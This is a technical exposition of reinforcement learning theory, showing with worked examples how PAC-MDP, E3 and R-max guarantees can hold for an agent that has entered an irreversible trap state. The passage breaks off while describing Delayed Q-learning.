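# Why PAC-MDP guarantees can be met by an agent that has fallen into a trap

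## What does a PAC-MDP guarantee promise?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, trying to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A few reinforcement learning algorithms have a PAC-MDP guarantee, which means that, with high probability, the number of steps at which the agent does clearly worse than it could stays below a fixed limit, however long the agent runs. The best known of these algorithms are E3, R-max and Delayed Q-learning. MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent's environment. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a notion that Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, traces to Leslie Valiant's work on learning to classify.

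An agent can satisfy a PAC-MDP guarantee even if it has permanently reduced the reward it can earn. This is possible because of the exact wording of the definition, which builds on a few simpler ones.

### States, rewards and value

*Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) gives the standard description of the environment, which has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. At each step the agent observes its current state and chooses an action. It then receives a reward between 0 and 1 and moves at random to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action.

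The definitions will all use the example of a machine that is either running or broken, which the agent can operate slowly or fast. While the machine runs, slow operation earns 0.5 per step and does no damage. Fast operation earns 1 per step but has a 10% chance of breaking the machine each time. A broken machine never recovers. Operating it slowly earns 0.1 per step, and operating it fast earns nothing.

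A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Under a stationary policy, the choice depends only on the current state, as in "always operate slowly". The discount factor γ, a number below 1, lets us compare policies by adding up rewards over an endless future. A reward that arrives j steps from now is multiplied by γ^j. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its original value.

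The value of a policy from a given state is the expected sum of future rewards, discounted in this way. A constant reward of r per step has value r/(1−γ), so a reward of 0.5 at every step with γ = 0.99 has value 50. Since no reward exceeds 1, the value is at most 1/(1−γ), which is 100 for this γ.

V* denotes the value under the best possible behaviour. It satisfies an equation that links each state to its successors:

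V*(s) = the largest, over actions a, of [ R(s,a) + γ · Σ T(s′|s,a) · V*(s′) ]

Here R(s,a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, T(s′|s,a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and the sum runs over all next states. For the broken machine, V* is 10, from a reward of 0.1 at every step. For the running machine, V* is 50, from always operating slowly. Operating fast for one step and slowly from then on is worth less, 1 + 0.99 × (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 10) = 46.54, and operating fast until the machine breaks and slowly from then on is worth only about 18. V* depends on the state and not on how the agent reached it, and in a discounted MDP a single stationary policy attains V* from every state.

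### Traps, and environments without them

A trap is a state, or a set of states, that the agent cannot leave and in which even the best behaviour yields much less than the agent could have had before it entered. The broken machine is one. A state that pays a reward of 1 for ever may also have no exit, but it is not a trap because the agent loses nothing by staying there. *TW-CRL* (2025), a paper on learning reward functions from demonstrations, rules out such cases by defining trap states as the non-goal states from which every action leads to another trap state, as when a robot pushes the object it should deliver off the table. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead defines a trap by the loss, as a state that forces regret, the reward lost compared with an optimal policy, to grow at least linearly with time. The broken machine fits this definition because, without discounting,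 the agent loses at least 0.4 per step for as long as it runs.

In a communicating MDP, some policy leads from any state to any other, so there are no traps. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025), for example, assumes that the MDP is communicating. A non-communicating MDP can also be free of traps, for instance if it splits into two equally good halves. Even when a way out exists, it may be of little use to an agent that discounts future rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward a thousand steps away is weighted by less than one ten-thousandth.

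Part of the literature calls the same property "ergodic". Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, informally describe an ergodic environment as one where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Their counterexample is a robot helicopter, which cannot recover on its own after a crash. Elsewhere, "ergodic" describes the random sequence of states that results from following a policy, and means roughly that the long-run frequencies of the states do not depend on the starting point. *Weak Convergence Analysis of Online Neural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2024) uses "communicating" for the MDP and "ergodicity" for the sequences. A communicating MDP can still produce a sequence that is not ergodic. For example, two rooms joined by an open door form a communicating MDP, but under the policy "stay where you are" the agent never leaves the room it started in,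 so the long-run frequencies depend on the starting point. "Communicating" has only one meaning, so it is the clearer word for the environment, and it is what Moldovan and Abbeel mean by "ergodic".

### One unbroken path

The definition of the guarantee comes from Kakade's doctoral thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003), which sorts learning problems by the learner's access to its environment. The strongest form of access is a simulator that returns a sample outcome for any state and action the learner chooses. A weaker form is a reset, in which something outside the agent returns it to a start state and undoes whatever it has done. In the example, a reset would mean that somebody replaces the broken machine.

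Kakade's "online simulation model" has neither. The agent starts in some state and "must follow one unbroken chain of experience". It knows which states and actions exist, but it must learn the transition probabilities by acting, and each action affects the state it must act from next. Kakade calls this the most challenging of the settings. The agent has no training period in which mistakes don't count, so it has to live with the results of its early ones. Claude-Nicolas Fiechter had earlier proved that efficient learning is possible when the agent can reset itself, but a PAC-MDP guarantee does not assume a reset.

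### An algorithm has a memory

A learner cannot follow a single stationary policy, because it has to act differently in the same state as it learns more. Kakade therefore separates policies from algorithms, and defines an algorithm as a function from whole histories to actions. At step t, the algorithm A chooses its next action based on c_t, the history of states, actions and rewards ending with the current state s_t.

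Its value, too, depends on the history:

V^A(c_t) = E[ r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + … | c_t ]

This is the expected discounted reward from step t onwards if A keeps choosing the actions, given the history so far. Two agents running the same algorithm can be in the same state and have different values because one has learned more. Many papers simplify the notation. For example, Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, write the value as a function of s_t alone but warn that it depends on the entire history.

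This quantity depends on the algorithm's future actions, so it includes mistakes that the algorithm has yet to make. Suppose an algorithm operates the machine slowly for 500 steps, tries fast operation once, then goes back to slow operation for good. At the trial step its value is 46.54, which is 3.46 short of V*. One step earlier, when it is still operating slowly and has made no mistake, its value is already 3.43 short. The shortfall shrinks by one per cent for each further step back.

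### The definition

Kakade calls an algorithm ε-near-optimal at step t if its value at c_t is at least V*(s_t) − ε. When it falls below that level, the step is a non-ε-optimal step. The total number of such steps over the whole run is the sample complexity of exploration. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, took this over as their standard and called an algorithm PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1−δ,

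the number of steps t with V^A(c_t) < V*(s_t) − ε is at most P(S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/(1−γ))

where S and A (here a number, not the algorithm) count the states and actions, and P is some polynomial. They also required the computation at each step to be polynomial; Strehl, Li and Littman later dropped this from the plain term "PAC-MDP" and kept it for "efficient PAC-MDP". The wording remains in use. *EUBRL* (2025), a paper on Bayesian reinforcement learning, restates it almost unchanged, and *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) contains a theorem of the same form.

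ε is the tolerance, in units of value. In the example with the single fast trial, the trial and the 123 steps before it are all non-ε-optimal at ε = 1. At ε = 5 none of them are, although the trial has a one-in-ten chance of ruining the machine. Szita and Szepesvári (2010), in *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds*, mention a narrower count, which includes only the steps where the chosen action would lose more than ε in value even if the best behaviour followed it. By that count, the trial is one mistake at ε = 1. They note that any bound on Kakade's count is also a bound on the narrower one. Kakade multiplies all values by 1−γ to make them lie between 0 and 1, so a tolerance of 1 at γ = 0.99 becomes 0.01 on his scale.

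The number δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. It can fail because transitions are random, and an unlucky sequence can mislead any learner. With δ = 0.05, at least 95 per cent of runs stay within the bound, and the theorem doesn't cover the rest. Szita and Szepesvári require the bound to be polynomial in log(1/δ), which is stricter than requiring it to be polynomial in 1/δ. Cutting δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies 1/δ by a hundred but only doubles its logarithm.

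A polynomial ceiling cannot grow exponentially with the size of the problem. With two actions and 20 states there are about a million ways of assigning an action to each state, and with 40 states about a trillion, so an algorithm that tried every stationary policy in turn would not qualify. Lattimore and Hutter assume that each action has at most two possible next states and prove a ceiling on bad steps proportional, apart from logarithmic factors, to SA/(ε²(1−γ)³). Doubling the number of states roughly doubles this ceiling. A polynomial ceiling can still be very large, since halving ε roughly quadruples this one and moving γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies it by about a thousand.

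P does not depend on the length of the run. Kakade stresses that however long the algorithm runs, at most a fixed number of steps can be non-ε-optimal. If that limit is one million, a run of a billion steps contains at least 999 million near-optimal ones, and in an endless run the share of bad steps approaches zero. He adds that this shows only that the agent acts near-optimally from "those states it happens to visit", not that it has found a near-optimal policy from every state.

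The guarantee also doesn't limit when the bad steps occur. Strehl and Littman argue that no such limit is possible, because an agent may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of the state space and will have to make mistakes when it first gets there. The guarantee doesn't limit how bad a bad step may be, either. With ε = 1, a step that falls short by 1.01 and a step that falls short by 40 each add one to the count.

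In current work, "PAC" often describes a different guarantee, about a policy that the learner outputs after interacting with the environment. In *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, that policy must be within ε of the best available one with probability 1−δ. A PAC-MDP algorithm must instead behave well at all but the permitted number of steps. It outputs no final policy, and it need not detect when it has begun to behave well.

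### The state used for comparison

The ceiling must hold in every finite MDP of the given size, including those with traps, and Szita and Szepesvári spell out that it must hold whatever the starting state. An agent that does not know its environment may walk into a trap before it has any reason to suspect one. Strehl and Littman describe an extreme case in which the first action leads to one of two disconnected regions, one with large rewards and one with small. If the standard were V* of the starting state, an agent that guessed wrong would fall short of it forever, however well it behaved afterwards. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, who devised E3, considered near-optimal return from the initial state as a goal but gave it up because early mistakes are inevitable in an unknown environment and discounting makes it impossible to recover from them.

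Kakade's standard is V*(s_t), the best the agent can still do from its current state. He calls the criterion "somewhat self-referential" because it judges the algorithm at states along the path that the algorithm itself produced. The agent's earlier actions therefore affect the standard. If the agent chooses a fast step that breaks the machine, V*(s_t) drops from 50 to 10.

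## How can an agent that has ruined its prospects count as near-optimal?

An invented two-state environment, small enough to check by hand, shows how such a drop in the standard affects the count.

In the first state, s0, the agent can choose "stay" or "door". "Stay" earns 0.5 and keeps the agent in s0. "Door" earns nothing and moves it to the second state, X, where every action earns nothing and leads back to X. With γ = 0.99, V*(s0) is 50, because staying for ever is optimal, and V*(X) is 0. Let ε be 1. A step in s0 then counts as non-ε-optimal if the algorithm's value is below 49. A step in X counts only if the algorithm's value is below −1, which is impossible because no reward is negative, so the agent is near-optimal in X whatever it does.

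### What R-max does at the door

R-max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz devised, assumes that anything it has not tried enough is as good as possible. In the version that Strehl and colleagues analyse, it counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Until the count for a state-action pair reaches a number m, the pair is unknown and has the highest possible value, which is 100 here. After m tries the pair is known, and R-max works out its value from the rewards and next states it observed in those tries. At every step it takes the action with the highest current value. Its optimism about untried actions, a principle called "optimism in the face of uncertainty", makes it explore without a separate instruction to do so.

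The formal guarantee requires an m that depends on ε, δ, γ and the size of the environment, but experimenters usually tune m instead. When Strehl and Littman compared algorithms on two small test environments, R-max did best with m = 16 on one and m = 6 on the other.

At the first step in s0, both actions are unknown and have the value 100, so the choice depends on how the program breaks ties. If it picks the door, the algorithm's value at that step is 0, which is 50 short of V*(s0), so the step counts. The agent is now in X, where R-max keeps exploring and tries each action m times before it learns that none of them has any value. None of these steps counts, because no agent could earn more than 0 there, so the total for the whole endless run is one.

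Suppose instead that the program prefers "stay" while the two are tied. After m tries "stay" is known, and R-max computes its value as

Q(s0, stay) = 0.5 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.5

The 100 in this sum is the value of the untried door, the best action available once the agent is back in s0. The door still has the value 100, so R-max opens it. A larger m only postpones this, since "stay" would have to give the maximum reward of 1 to match the door. The agent also has no evidence against the door, which in a mirrored environment could lead to the best reward available.

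In this second run steps before the door count too, as they did before the single fast trial on the machine. With k steps to go before the door, the agent will earn 0.5 k times and then nothing:

V^A = 0.5 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99^(k−1)) = 50 × (1 − 0.99^k)

The shortfall k steps before the door is therefore 50 × 0.99^k. It is 50 at the door, 18.3 a hundred steps earlier and 1.002 at k = 389. At k = 390 it is 0.992, which is within the tolerance. So the total includes the door and up to 389 steps before it, which makes it m + 1 when m is at most 389, and 390 when m is larger. Szita and Szepesvári's narrower count, based only on the chosen action, would be one in every case.

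All of these totals are tiny compared with the bound in R-max's theorem, which for this environment is about eight trillion steps before constants and logarithmic factors. The agent loses all the reward it had to lose while taking only a very small fraction of the suboptimal steps the theorem allows.

Kakade calls the steps that count "exploration" and all the others "exploitation". Langford's encyclopedia entry, *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, describes going back over the record of a run and marking some of the actions as exploration, with a guarantee that the rest follow an ε-optimal policy. In the run where R-max opens the door at once, only the first action gets a mark. The agent's tries in X get none, even though it takes unknown actions there to find out what they do. They therefore count as exploitation, although the agent will never earn anything again.

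### Counting mistakes and measuring loss

The count can be compared with how much of the original 50 the agent has given up, measured from the first step.

| Stays before the door | Value lost from the start (of 50) | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1 |
| 10 | 45.2 | 11 |
| 100 | 18.3 | 101 |
| 389 | 1.0 | 390 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 390 |

The two columns move in opposite directions. Opening the door at once is the worst thing an agent can do in this environment, yet it gives the lowest count of any run that ends in X. The value lost, measured from the start, shrinks the later the agent opens the door, but only because of discounting. Without discounting, every agent in the table loses 0.5 per step after it enters X.

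One reason for the mismatch is that the count ignores the size of a shortfall. The door, with a shortfall of 50, adds the same amount to the total as the step 389 places before it, with a shortfall of 1.002. To turn a count into a bound on loss, Strehl and Littman have to assume that every counted step loses 1/(1−γ), the maximum possible. In *Unifying PAC and Regret*, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) draw the contrast for tasks divided into episodes. A PAC bound limits the number of episodes whose error is above a fixed ε, while regret adds up all the errors. They object that a sum cannot distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones, as a doctor would want to distinguish rare severe complications from frequent minor side effects. But a count at a single ε leaves out the minor side effects and treats all complications above the threshold alike, whether moderate or fatal.

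Replacing the count with a sum would not fix the door example. If one adds up the shortfalls at every step, each measured against V* of the current state, the total is 50 when the agent opens the door at once and nearly 5,000 when it stays a thousand times first, so the immediate fall still looks best. This happens because V* changes with the agent's state. The sum includes the loss at the door and in the steps leading up to it, but once the agent is in X, V* is 0 and there is no further shortfall. Each of the million steps that follow earns 0.5 less than it could have if the door had stayed shut, but none of them adds to the count or the sum.

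An agent that learns slowly and harmlessly can therefore do much worse by this measure than one that ruins its prospects. Suppose s0 has a third action, "inspect", which earns nothing and leaves the agent where it is. A cautious agent inspects the door 400 times, never opens it, and then stays for ever. With k inspections to go, its value is 50 × (1 − 0.99^k) below V*. This gap is more than 1 whenever k is at least 3, so 398 steps count. Over a million steps this agent collects 499,800 in reward, while the agent that opens the door at once collects nothing but has a count of one.

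Measured from the first step, the cautious agent's 400 unrewarded inspections make it lose 49.1 of the available 50, almost as much as the door does. Because discounting penalizes early delays so heavily, *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) asks only that the learner eventually have a near-optimal policy from its current state, with the clock restarted there. This is reasonable for the cautious agent, whose slow start did no lasting damage and which now behaves perfectly. The standard was introduced to deal with early delays, not traps, but restarting the clock in X also removes the loss caused by the door from the evaluation.

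Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) make a similar observation in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. In their "Heaven or Hell" environment, one first action leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. Some forms of regret, and a related notion of long-run optimality, compare the agent with a reference policy on the states the agent itself visits. Under such measures, they write, an agent that enters Hell is "considered successful", since all actions are equivalent from then on. They list this comparison alongside resets and communicating environments, as a less obvious way of assuming that every error is recoverable.

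The grouping is useful, but the approaches differ in what they assume. A theorem that assumes resets or a communicating environment no longer applies if that assumption is false. The moving standard makes no such assumption, so a PAC-MDP theorem stays true in an environment full of traps. Readers can therefore easily miss that the theorem gives no protection against traps.

One can also argue that the moving standard is the fair one. Strehl and Littman explain Fiechter's use of resets as a way to avoid "unfairly penalizing" a learner whose first choice was arbitrary and happened to be wrong. This is a good reason not to call R-max badly designed for opening the door, but it matters less to the agent's owner, who has lost the 0.5 per step either way.

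### Shallower, riskier and slower traps

X is an extreme case because no action there earns any reward. Suppose instead that every action in X earns 0.1. V*(X) rises to 10, and opening the door is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, which is 40.1 less than the optimal value of 50. An agent that opens the door on its first step still has a count of one. If it stays for a while before opening the door, its shortfall k steps before the opening is 40.1 × 0.99^k, and at most 368 steps count, compared with 390 when X earns nothing.

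More steps can count if the agent can do well or badly inside the trap, as with the broken machine. Suppose one action in X earns 0.1 and another earns nothing. V*(X) is still 10, so a step in X now counts if the algorithm's value is below 9. If m is 100 and R-max tries the worthless action first, its value with k of these tries left is 10 × 0.99^k. This is below 9 for every k from 11 upwards, so 90 of the 100 tries count. An agent that opened the door at once would then have 91 steps that count, one for losing four fifths of its prospects and 90 for being slow to make the best of the remaining fifth. After the fall, the guarantee compares the agent only with the best it could do inside the trap.

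Most real dangers are matters of chance. Let the door earn nothing, as before, but let it lead back to s0 in 99 cases out of 100 and to X only in the remaining one, with X worth nothing again. An agent that uses this door once and then stays for good has, at the moment of use, the value

0.99 × (0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 0) = 49.005

This value is 0.995 below V*(s0), which is within the tolerance of 1, so the step does not count. No other step counts either, so the agent's total is zero even if it falls through and loses everything. The comparison uses expected values before the outcome and values from the new state after it, so the bad luck itself is never counted.

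R-max would use the door more than once. Let m be 100, and let R-max try the door before it tries staying. With j uses still to come, the shortfall is 50 × (1 − 0.9801^j), which exceeds 1 when j is at least 2, so every use except the hundredth counts while the agent remains in s0. A fall ends the counting, so an agent that falls through on its first use has a total of one. An agent that survives all hundred uses, which happens in about 37 per cent of runs, has a total of 99. It then learns that staying is better and earns 0.5 per step for ever.

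An agent that survives can also misjudge the risk. Strehl and Littman give a small example in which a state leads with equal probability to a safe state or to one with no way back. An agent can visit that state m times only if at least the first m − 1 visits ended safely, so it will estimate the chance of a safe outcome as either 1 or (m − 1)/m, when the true chance is one half. Similarly, an agent still in s0 after m uses of the risky door has never seen it lead to X and estimates the risk at zero. If the door gave a reward of 0.9 per use, the survivor would value it at 90 and keep using it until it fell into X. The true value of always using the door is only about 45, less than the 50 from staying.

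This does not invalidate the theorem. Strehl and Littman prove that the probability of an agent observing any particular series of outcomes is at most what it would be if the draws were independent. The chance of 1,000 safe uses in a row is then at most 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000, so for a large enough m, agents with this false belief are rare enough to fall within δ. But survivors with the false belief are rare because almost all the other agents are already in X, so the theorem is little help to the agent.

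In the last variant, the agent loses its prospects a little at a time. It moves on a staircase of 101 levels with no way up. The action "stay" earns 0.5 on the top level and 0.005 less on each level down, reaching zero at the bottom. The action "down" earns the same reward as "stay" but moves the agent one level lower. V* is 50 at the top and falls by 0.5 with each level. One move down therefore loses 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495 in value, half the tolerance.

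With m = 99 and ties broken in favor of "stay", R-max stays 99 times on every level of the staircase. "Stay" is then known and has a value of at most 99.5, while "down" is unknown and has a value of 100, so R-max moves down. It cannot return to a level, so it tries each "down" move only once. The agent descends one level every 100 steps and reaches the bottom after 10,000 steps.

At each move down, the algorithm's shortfall includes that move and all the later ones, discounted by the time until they happen:

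0.495 × (1 + 0.99^100 + 0.99^200 + …) ≈ 0.78

This is the largest shortfall in the run, and it is below 1, so no step counts toward the sample complexity. R-max was near-optimal at every step, even though it took the agent from the best state in the environment to the worst.

Dann and colleagues describe a related gap in PAC bounds, which an algorithm can satisfy even if its error is above ε/2 in every episode forever. They note that many algorithms behave this way because they stop learning once they have found an ε-optimal policy. In their setting each episode starts afresh, so an error of ε/2 loses that much value in one episode and does not affect the next. On the staircase, each small error also lowers the standard for the following step, and the errors add up to the entire value of the start state.

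A smaller ε does make a difference here. At ε = 0.1, with m unchanged, all 10,000 steps of the descent count. But ε has to be small compared with the height of a single stair, and a designer who does not know the environment won't know that height.

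## What exactly do the theorems for E3, R-max and Delayed Q-learning say?

The step count used for the door and the staircase dates from 2003. E3 and the original R-max are older, and their theorems use other standards, such as the best the agent can do from the state in which it stops, or the best long-run average reward. Being in X does not count as a failure under any of these theorems, though the reasons differ.

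### E3 with discounting

E3, first published in 1998, has a finite bound on learning time in general MDPs, without a reset. Kearns and Singh write that earlier guarantees for general MDPs were asymptotic. For example, Watkins's Q-learning converges to the optimal values if the agent visits every state infinitely often, but this result doesn't bound the time it takes. The condition also excludes traps, since an agent that has opened the door can never visit s0 again.

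E3 is short for "Explicit Explore or Exploit". In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there, which Kearns and Singh call balanced wandering. A state becomes known once the agent has tried every action there a set number of times. Whenever the agent reaches a known state, it computes two policies on a model that contains only the known states and one artificial state standing for everything else. The first policy earns the most reward while staying among the known states, and the second is the most likely to reach an unknown state within a fixed number of steps. If the first policy's value is close enough to V*, the agent stops and outputs that policy. Otherwise it follows the second.

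This comparison requires V*, which a learner does not have. Kearns and Singh first assume V* is given, then remove the assumption by making the agent explore first. The agent follows the exploring policy as long as that policy's chance of reaching an unknown state exceeds a small threshold, so it explores everything it can reach in a reasonable time before it settles on a policy.

For the discounted case, Kearns and Singh prove that in any MDP, including those with traps, E3 will with probability at least 1−δ halt in some state i and output a policy whose value from i is at least V*(i) − ε. The number of steps before it halts is polynomial in the number of states, 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/(1−γ) and the largest possible reward. The theorem does not specify which state i will be, a compromise that they say they "must settle" for under discounting.

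In the door example, E3 enters X by its second step at the latest. On the first step the agent has tried neither action, so it picks one arbitrarily. If it picks "stay", balanced wandering makes it open the door on the second step, because "door" is now the action it has tried least. R-max can delay opening the door for m steps if it breaks ties in favor of staying.

The agent wanders in X until X is known. It left s0 after one or two steps, so s0 never becomes known. The agent then calculates an exploring policy and an earning policy. The exploring policy has no chance of reaching an unknown state, because every action the agent has tried in X led back to X. The best earning policy is worth 0, which equals V*(X), so the agent halts in X and outputs a policy for X, which could be any policy. This is a valid certificate because no policy earns more from X.

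With the broken machine, the output is more useful, but the loss is much the same. The agent has to operate the running machine fast as often as slowly before it becomes a known state. If each speed must be tried 100 times, the machine survives all the fast tries with a probability of 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. So in nearly every run, the agent breaks the machine, learns that operating a broken machine slowly earns 0.1, and halts with the policy "operate slowly". That policy is worth 10, which is optimal for a broken machine, but the running machine was worth 50.

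The proof requires far more than 100 tries. The number grows with the fourth power of N·T·G/ε, where N is the number of states, T the number of steps after which discounted rewards no longer matter, and G the largest total reward in T steps. For the door example with ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, T is about 460, and the formula gives more than 10^22 tries of each action, before constant factors. An agent that followed it exactly would spend all this time in X, estimating very precisely that X has a value of zero. Kearns and Singh did not seriously try to minimize their bounds, and they expect practical versions to do much better.

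### E3 without discounting

Without discounting, Kearns and Singh judge a policy by its long-run average reward per step, so the effect of a slow start fades over time. An agent that earns nothing for its first thousand steps and 0.5 on every later step has an average of 0.4995 after a million steps. Because a learner can recover from its "youthful mistakes" under this measure, Kearns and Singh can set the more demanding goal that the reward the agent actually collects, mistakes included, should be near-optimal.

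The agent needs time to reach this goal, because even an optimal policy can take many steps to approach its long-run average reward. Kearns and Singh illustrate this with a state that gives no reward and has a small chance at each step of leading to a state that gives high reward forever. If the chance is one in a thousand and the good state gives a reward of 1 per step, the long-run average is 1, but the expected average over the first 10,000 steps is only about 0.9. They define the ε-return mixing time of a policy as the smallest T such that, from every start state, the expected average over any T or more steps is within ε of the policy's long-run average. In this example, it is about 10,000 for ε = 0.1.

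Their theorem for the undiscounted case compares the agent with all policies whose ε-return mixing time is at most T. With probability at least 1−δ, after a number of steps polynomial in T and the other quantities, the agent's average reward is within ε of the best long-run average that any of these policies achieves. The agent keeps collecting reward, rather than halting, until its high-reward periods make up for the time it spent exploring.

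This benchmark does not depend on the agent's current state. In the door example it would be 0.5, the long-run average of staying in s0, and an agent in X, whose average drops to 0, would fall short of it. This does not contradict the theorem, because Kearns and Singh restrict it to unichain MDPs, in which each policy has the same long-run state frequencies from every start state. The door example is multichain instead, because under the policy "stay" an agent remains in whichever of s0 or X it starts in.

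A unichain MDP can contain a state that the agent can never leave, but only if every policy ends up there. Suppose that running the machine slowly also breaks it, after a thousand steps on average. Every policy then eventually breaks the machine, and the best long-run average reward is 0.1 whether or not the machine is running at the start. An agent that breaks it within ten steps gives up about a thousand steps at a reward of 0.5, but this loss disappears in the long-run average. So the unichain assumption permits irreversible mistakes, but not ones that lower the best achievable long-run average.

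Kearns and Singh offer two ways to extend the undiscounted result to multichain MDPs. One requires only that the agent reach, in polynomial time, a state from which it has a near-optimal policy. This is the same as the discounted guarantee, and an agent in X meets it.

The alternative keeps a fixed benchmark but lowers it. For each policy, one takes the long-run average from the start state where that policy does worst, and the agent has to compete with the policy for which this figure is highest:

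benchmark = the largest, over policies π, of [ the smallest, over start states i, of U^π(i) ]

Here U^π(i) is the long-run average reward of π from i, and the benchmark covers only policies with a mixing time of at most T. In the door example, the policy "stay" has an average of 0.5 from s0 and 0 from X, while "door" has an average of 0 from both. Each policy's lowest average is 0, so the benchmark is 0 and the theorem guarantees an average reward of at least −ε. Since no reward is negative, every agent satisfies this, including one that acts at random.

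The guarantee is just as empty for an agent that never enters X. If s0 has a third action, "inspect", which earns nothing and changes nothing, an agent that always inspects also meets the benchmark, although it could earn 0.5 per step by staying. By Kakade's count, every one of its steps would be a mistake. A single worthless state with no exit reduces the benchmark to 0 for all agents, however large the environment, even if no path leads to that state from where they start.

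If the trap gives some reward, the guarantee requires a little more of the agent. In the machine example, always operating slowly earns 0.5 while the machine runs and 0.1 once it is broken, so the benchmark is 0.1. An agent that breaks the machine must still learn to operate it slowly, but no agent has to do better than a broken machine allows, even if its own machine is still running.

### R-max and the worst start state

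*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) builds this worst-start-state benchmark into its definition of value. The paper covers stochastic games, a wider class of environments than MDPs, in which an adversary also chooses an action at every step and can influence both the rewards and the next state. An MDP is the special case in which the adversary has only one action. The paper defines the value of a policy as the average reward per step that it guarantees against the worst adversary from the worst start state.

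The R-max theorem, like the undiscounted theorem for E3, compares the agent with the best policy whose ε-return mixing time is at most T. With probability at least 1−δ, R-max attains an expected average reward within 2ε of this policy's value, in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states and actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. In the door example every policy has value 0, for the reason already given, so the theorem guarantees an average of at least −2ε. The theorem therefore still holds if R-max opens the door on its first step.

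Brafman and Tennenholtz note that their definition may appear to make the learning task "too easy", and that readers could ask why the agent shouldn't aim for the best value over all states, or at least for the value of its initial state. They answer that their definition is the only reasonable choice, since a learner with no prior knowledge cannot be expected to guess the right first action, and that it leads to results as strong as those for E3. The comparison with E3 holds for its undiscounted version with the worst-start-state benchmark. The discounted theorem for E3 demands more of an agent that has not fallen into a trap, since it requires a near-optimal policy for the state where the agent halts. An agent that halts in s0 needs a policy worth at least 49, even though X exists.

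Brafman and Tennenholtz believe their R-max results are "primarily interesting" for irreducible games, in which every state is reachable from every other whatever fixed strategies the players follow. Their theorem covers other games too, but they write that it probably makes sense to consider only states from which it is not too hard to get to any other. In an irreducible game, the best long-run average reward does not depend on the start state, so a benchmark based on the worst start state is as high as one based on the best.

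Irreducibility is a stronger condition than the absence of traps. The two rooms joined by an open door form a communicating MDP but not an irreducible one, because an agent following the policy "stay where you are" never reaches the other room. Brafman and Tennenholtz equate their condition with the ergodicity assumption behind E3, but the 2002 version of that assumption is weaker because, as Kearns and Singh point out, a policy in a unichain MDP need not visit every state. For example, the machine that always breaks eventually is unichain, but no policy gets it running again.

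The earlier examples used a later version of R-max, which discounts rewards and values unknown actions at 1/(1−γ). The original maximizes the average reward over T steps and then replans. Both versions are optimistic about unknown actions, and both open the door.

### Kakade's count

The guarantees for E3 differ between the discounted case, where the algorithm halts, and the undiscounted case, where it keeps running and competes with policies that mix quickly. Kakade found this distinction somewhat artificial. Mixing times seemed to him irrelevant to how E3 behaves, and halting seemed unnecessary. He proposed letting the agent keep running and counting the steps at which it is not near-optimal from its current state.

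Later work adopted the form of his theorem for discounted rewards. For any MDP and any start state, there is an algorithm such that, with probability at least 1−δ, V^A(c_t) ≥ V*(s_t) − ε at all but a polynomial number of steps. The algorithm is a modified R-max. He also gives a parallel theorem for an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead without discounting. Neither theorem requires the MDP to be unichain.

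Kakade describes his result as stronger than the discounted theorem for E3, which yields a near-optimal policy from only one state. The difference matters when the agent may later reach a state it has not seen. Suppose that X has a one-in-a-billion chance per step of leading to a third state, Y, where one action earns 1 and another earns nothing. The chance is too small to affect the value of X noticeably, so E3 can halt in X without ever having seen Y, and its theorem does not cover the agent's behavior if it later reaches Y. Kakade's theorem still applies there, so the agent must find the better action without exceeding the bound on its total number of mistakes. In the original door example, the stronger result makes no difference, because an agent in X is near-optimal at every later step as well as at the one where it halts.

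He acknowledges that counting the steps that are not near-optimal is a rather different question from maximizing total reward over the run. He prefers the count because an agent that doesn't know its environment cannot reasonably be expected to find the best policy for the whole run. Recovering a statement about average reward, like the undiscounted one for E3, requires a run long enough for the counted steps to become a small fraction of it, as well as "appropriate additional ergodicity assumptions".

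A long run alone does not guarantee near-optimal average reward, since the agent that opens the door at once takes only one step that is not near-optimal and still averages a reward of 0. Near-optimal steps guarantee near-optimal total reward only if the agent's early choices cannot reduce the reward available later. The theorems for E3 without discounting include that condition. Kakade's theorem does not, so anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about total reward from it has to add the condition.

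With everything else fixed, his upper bound on the number of steps that are not near-optimal grows like S²A, which is also the number of transition probabilities in an MDP. His lower bound, the number of mistakes that any algorithm must make in some MDP, grows only like SA. This gap left it unclear whether an agent needs an accurate model of its whole environment to behave well.

### Delayed Q-learning

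*PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Strehl, Li, Wiewiora and colleagues, 2006) introduced Delayed Q-learning, which stores a single estimate for each state-action pair and no transition probabilities. Every estimate starts at 1/(1−γ), the highest value possible, and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. Once it has tried a pair m times, it averages, over those tries, the reward it received plus γ times its estimate for the next state. If this average is at least 2ε₁ below the current estimate, where ε₁ is a small constant, the average plus ε₁ becomes the new estimate. Otherwise the estimate stays the same, and if no other estimate changed during those tries, the agent stops trying to update that pair until one does.

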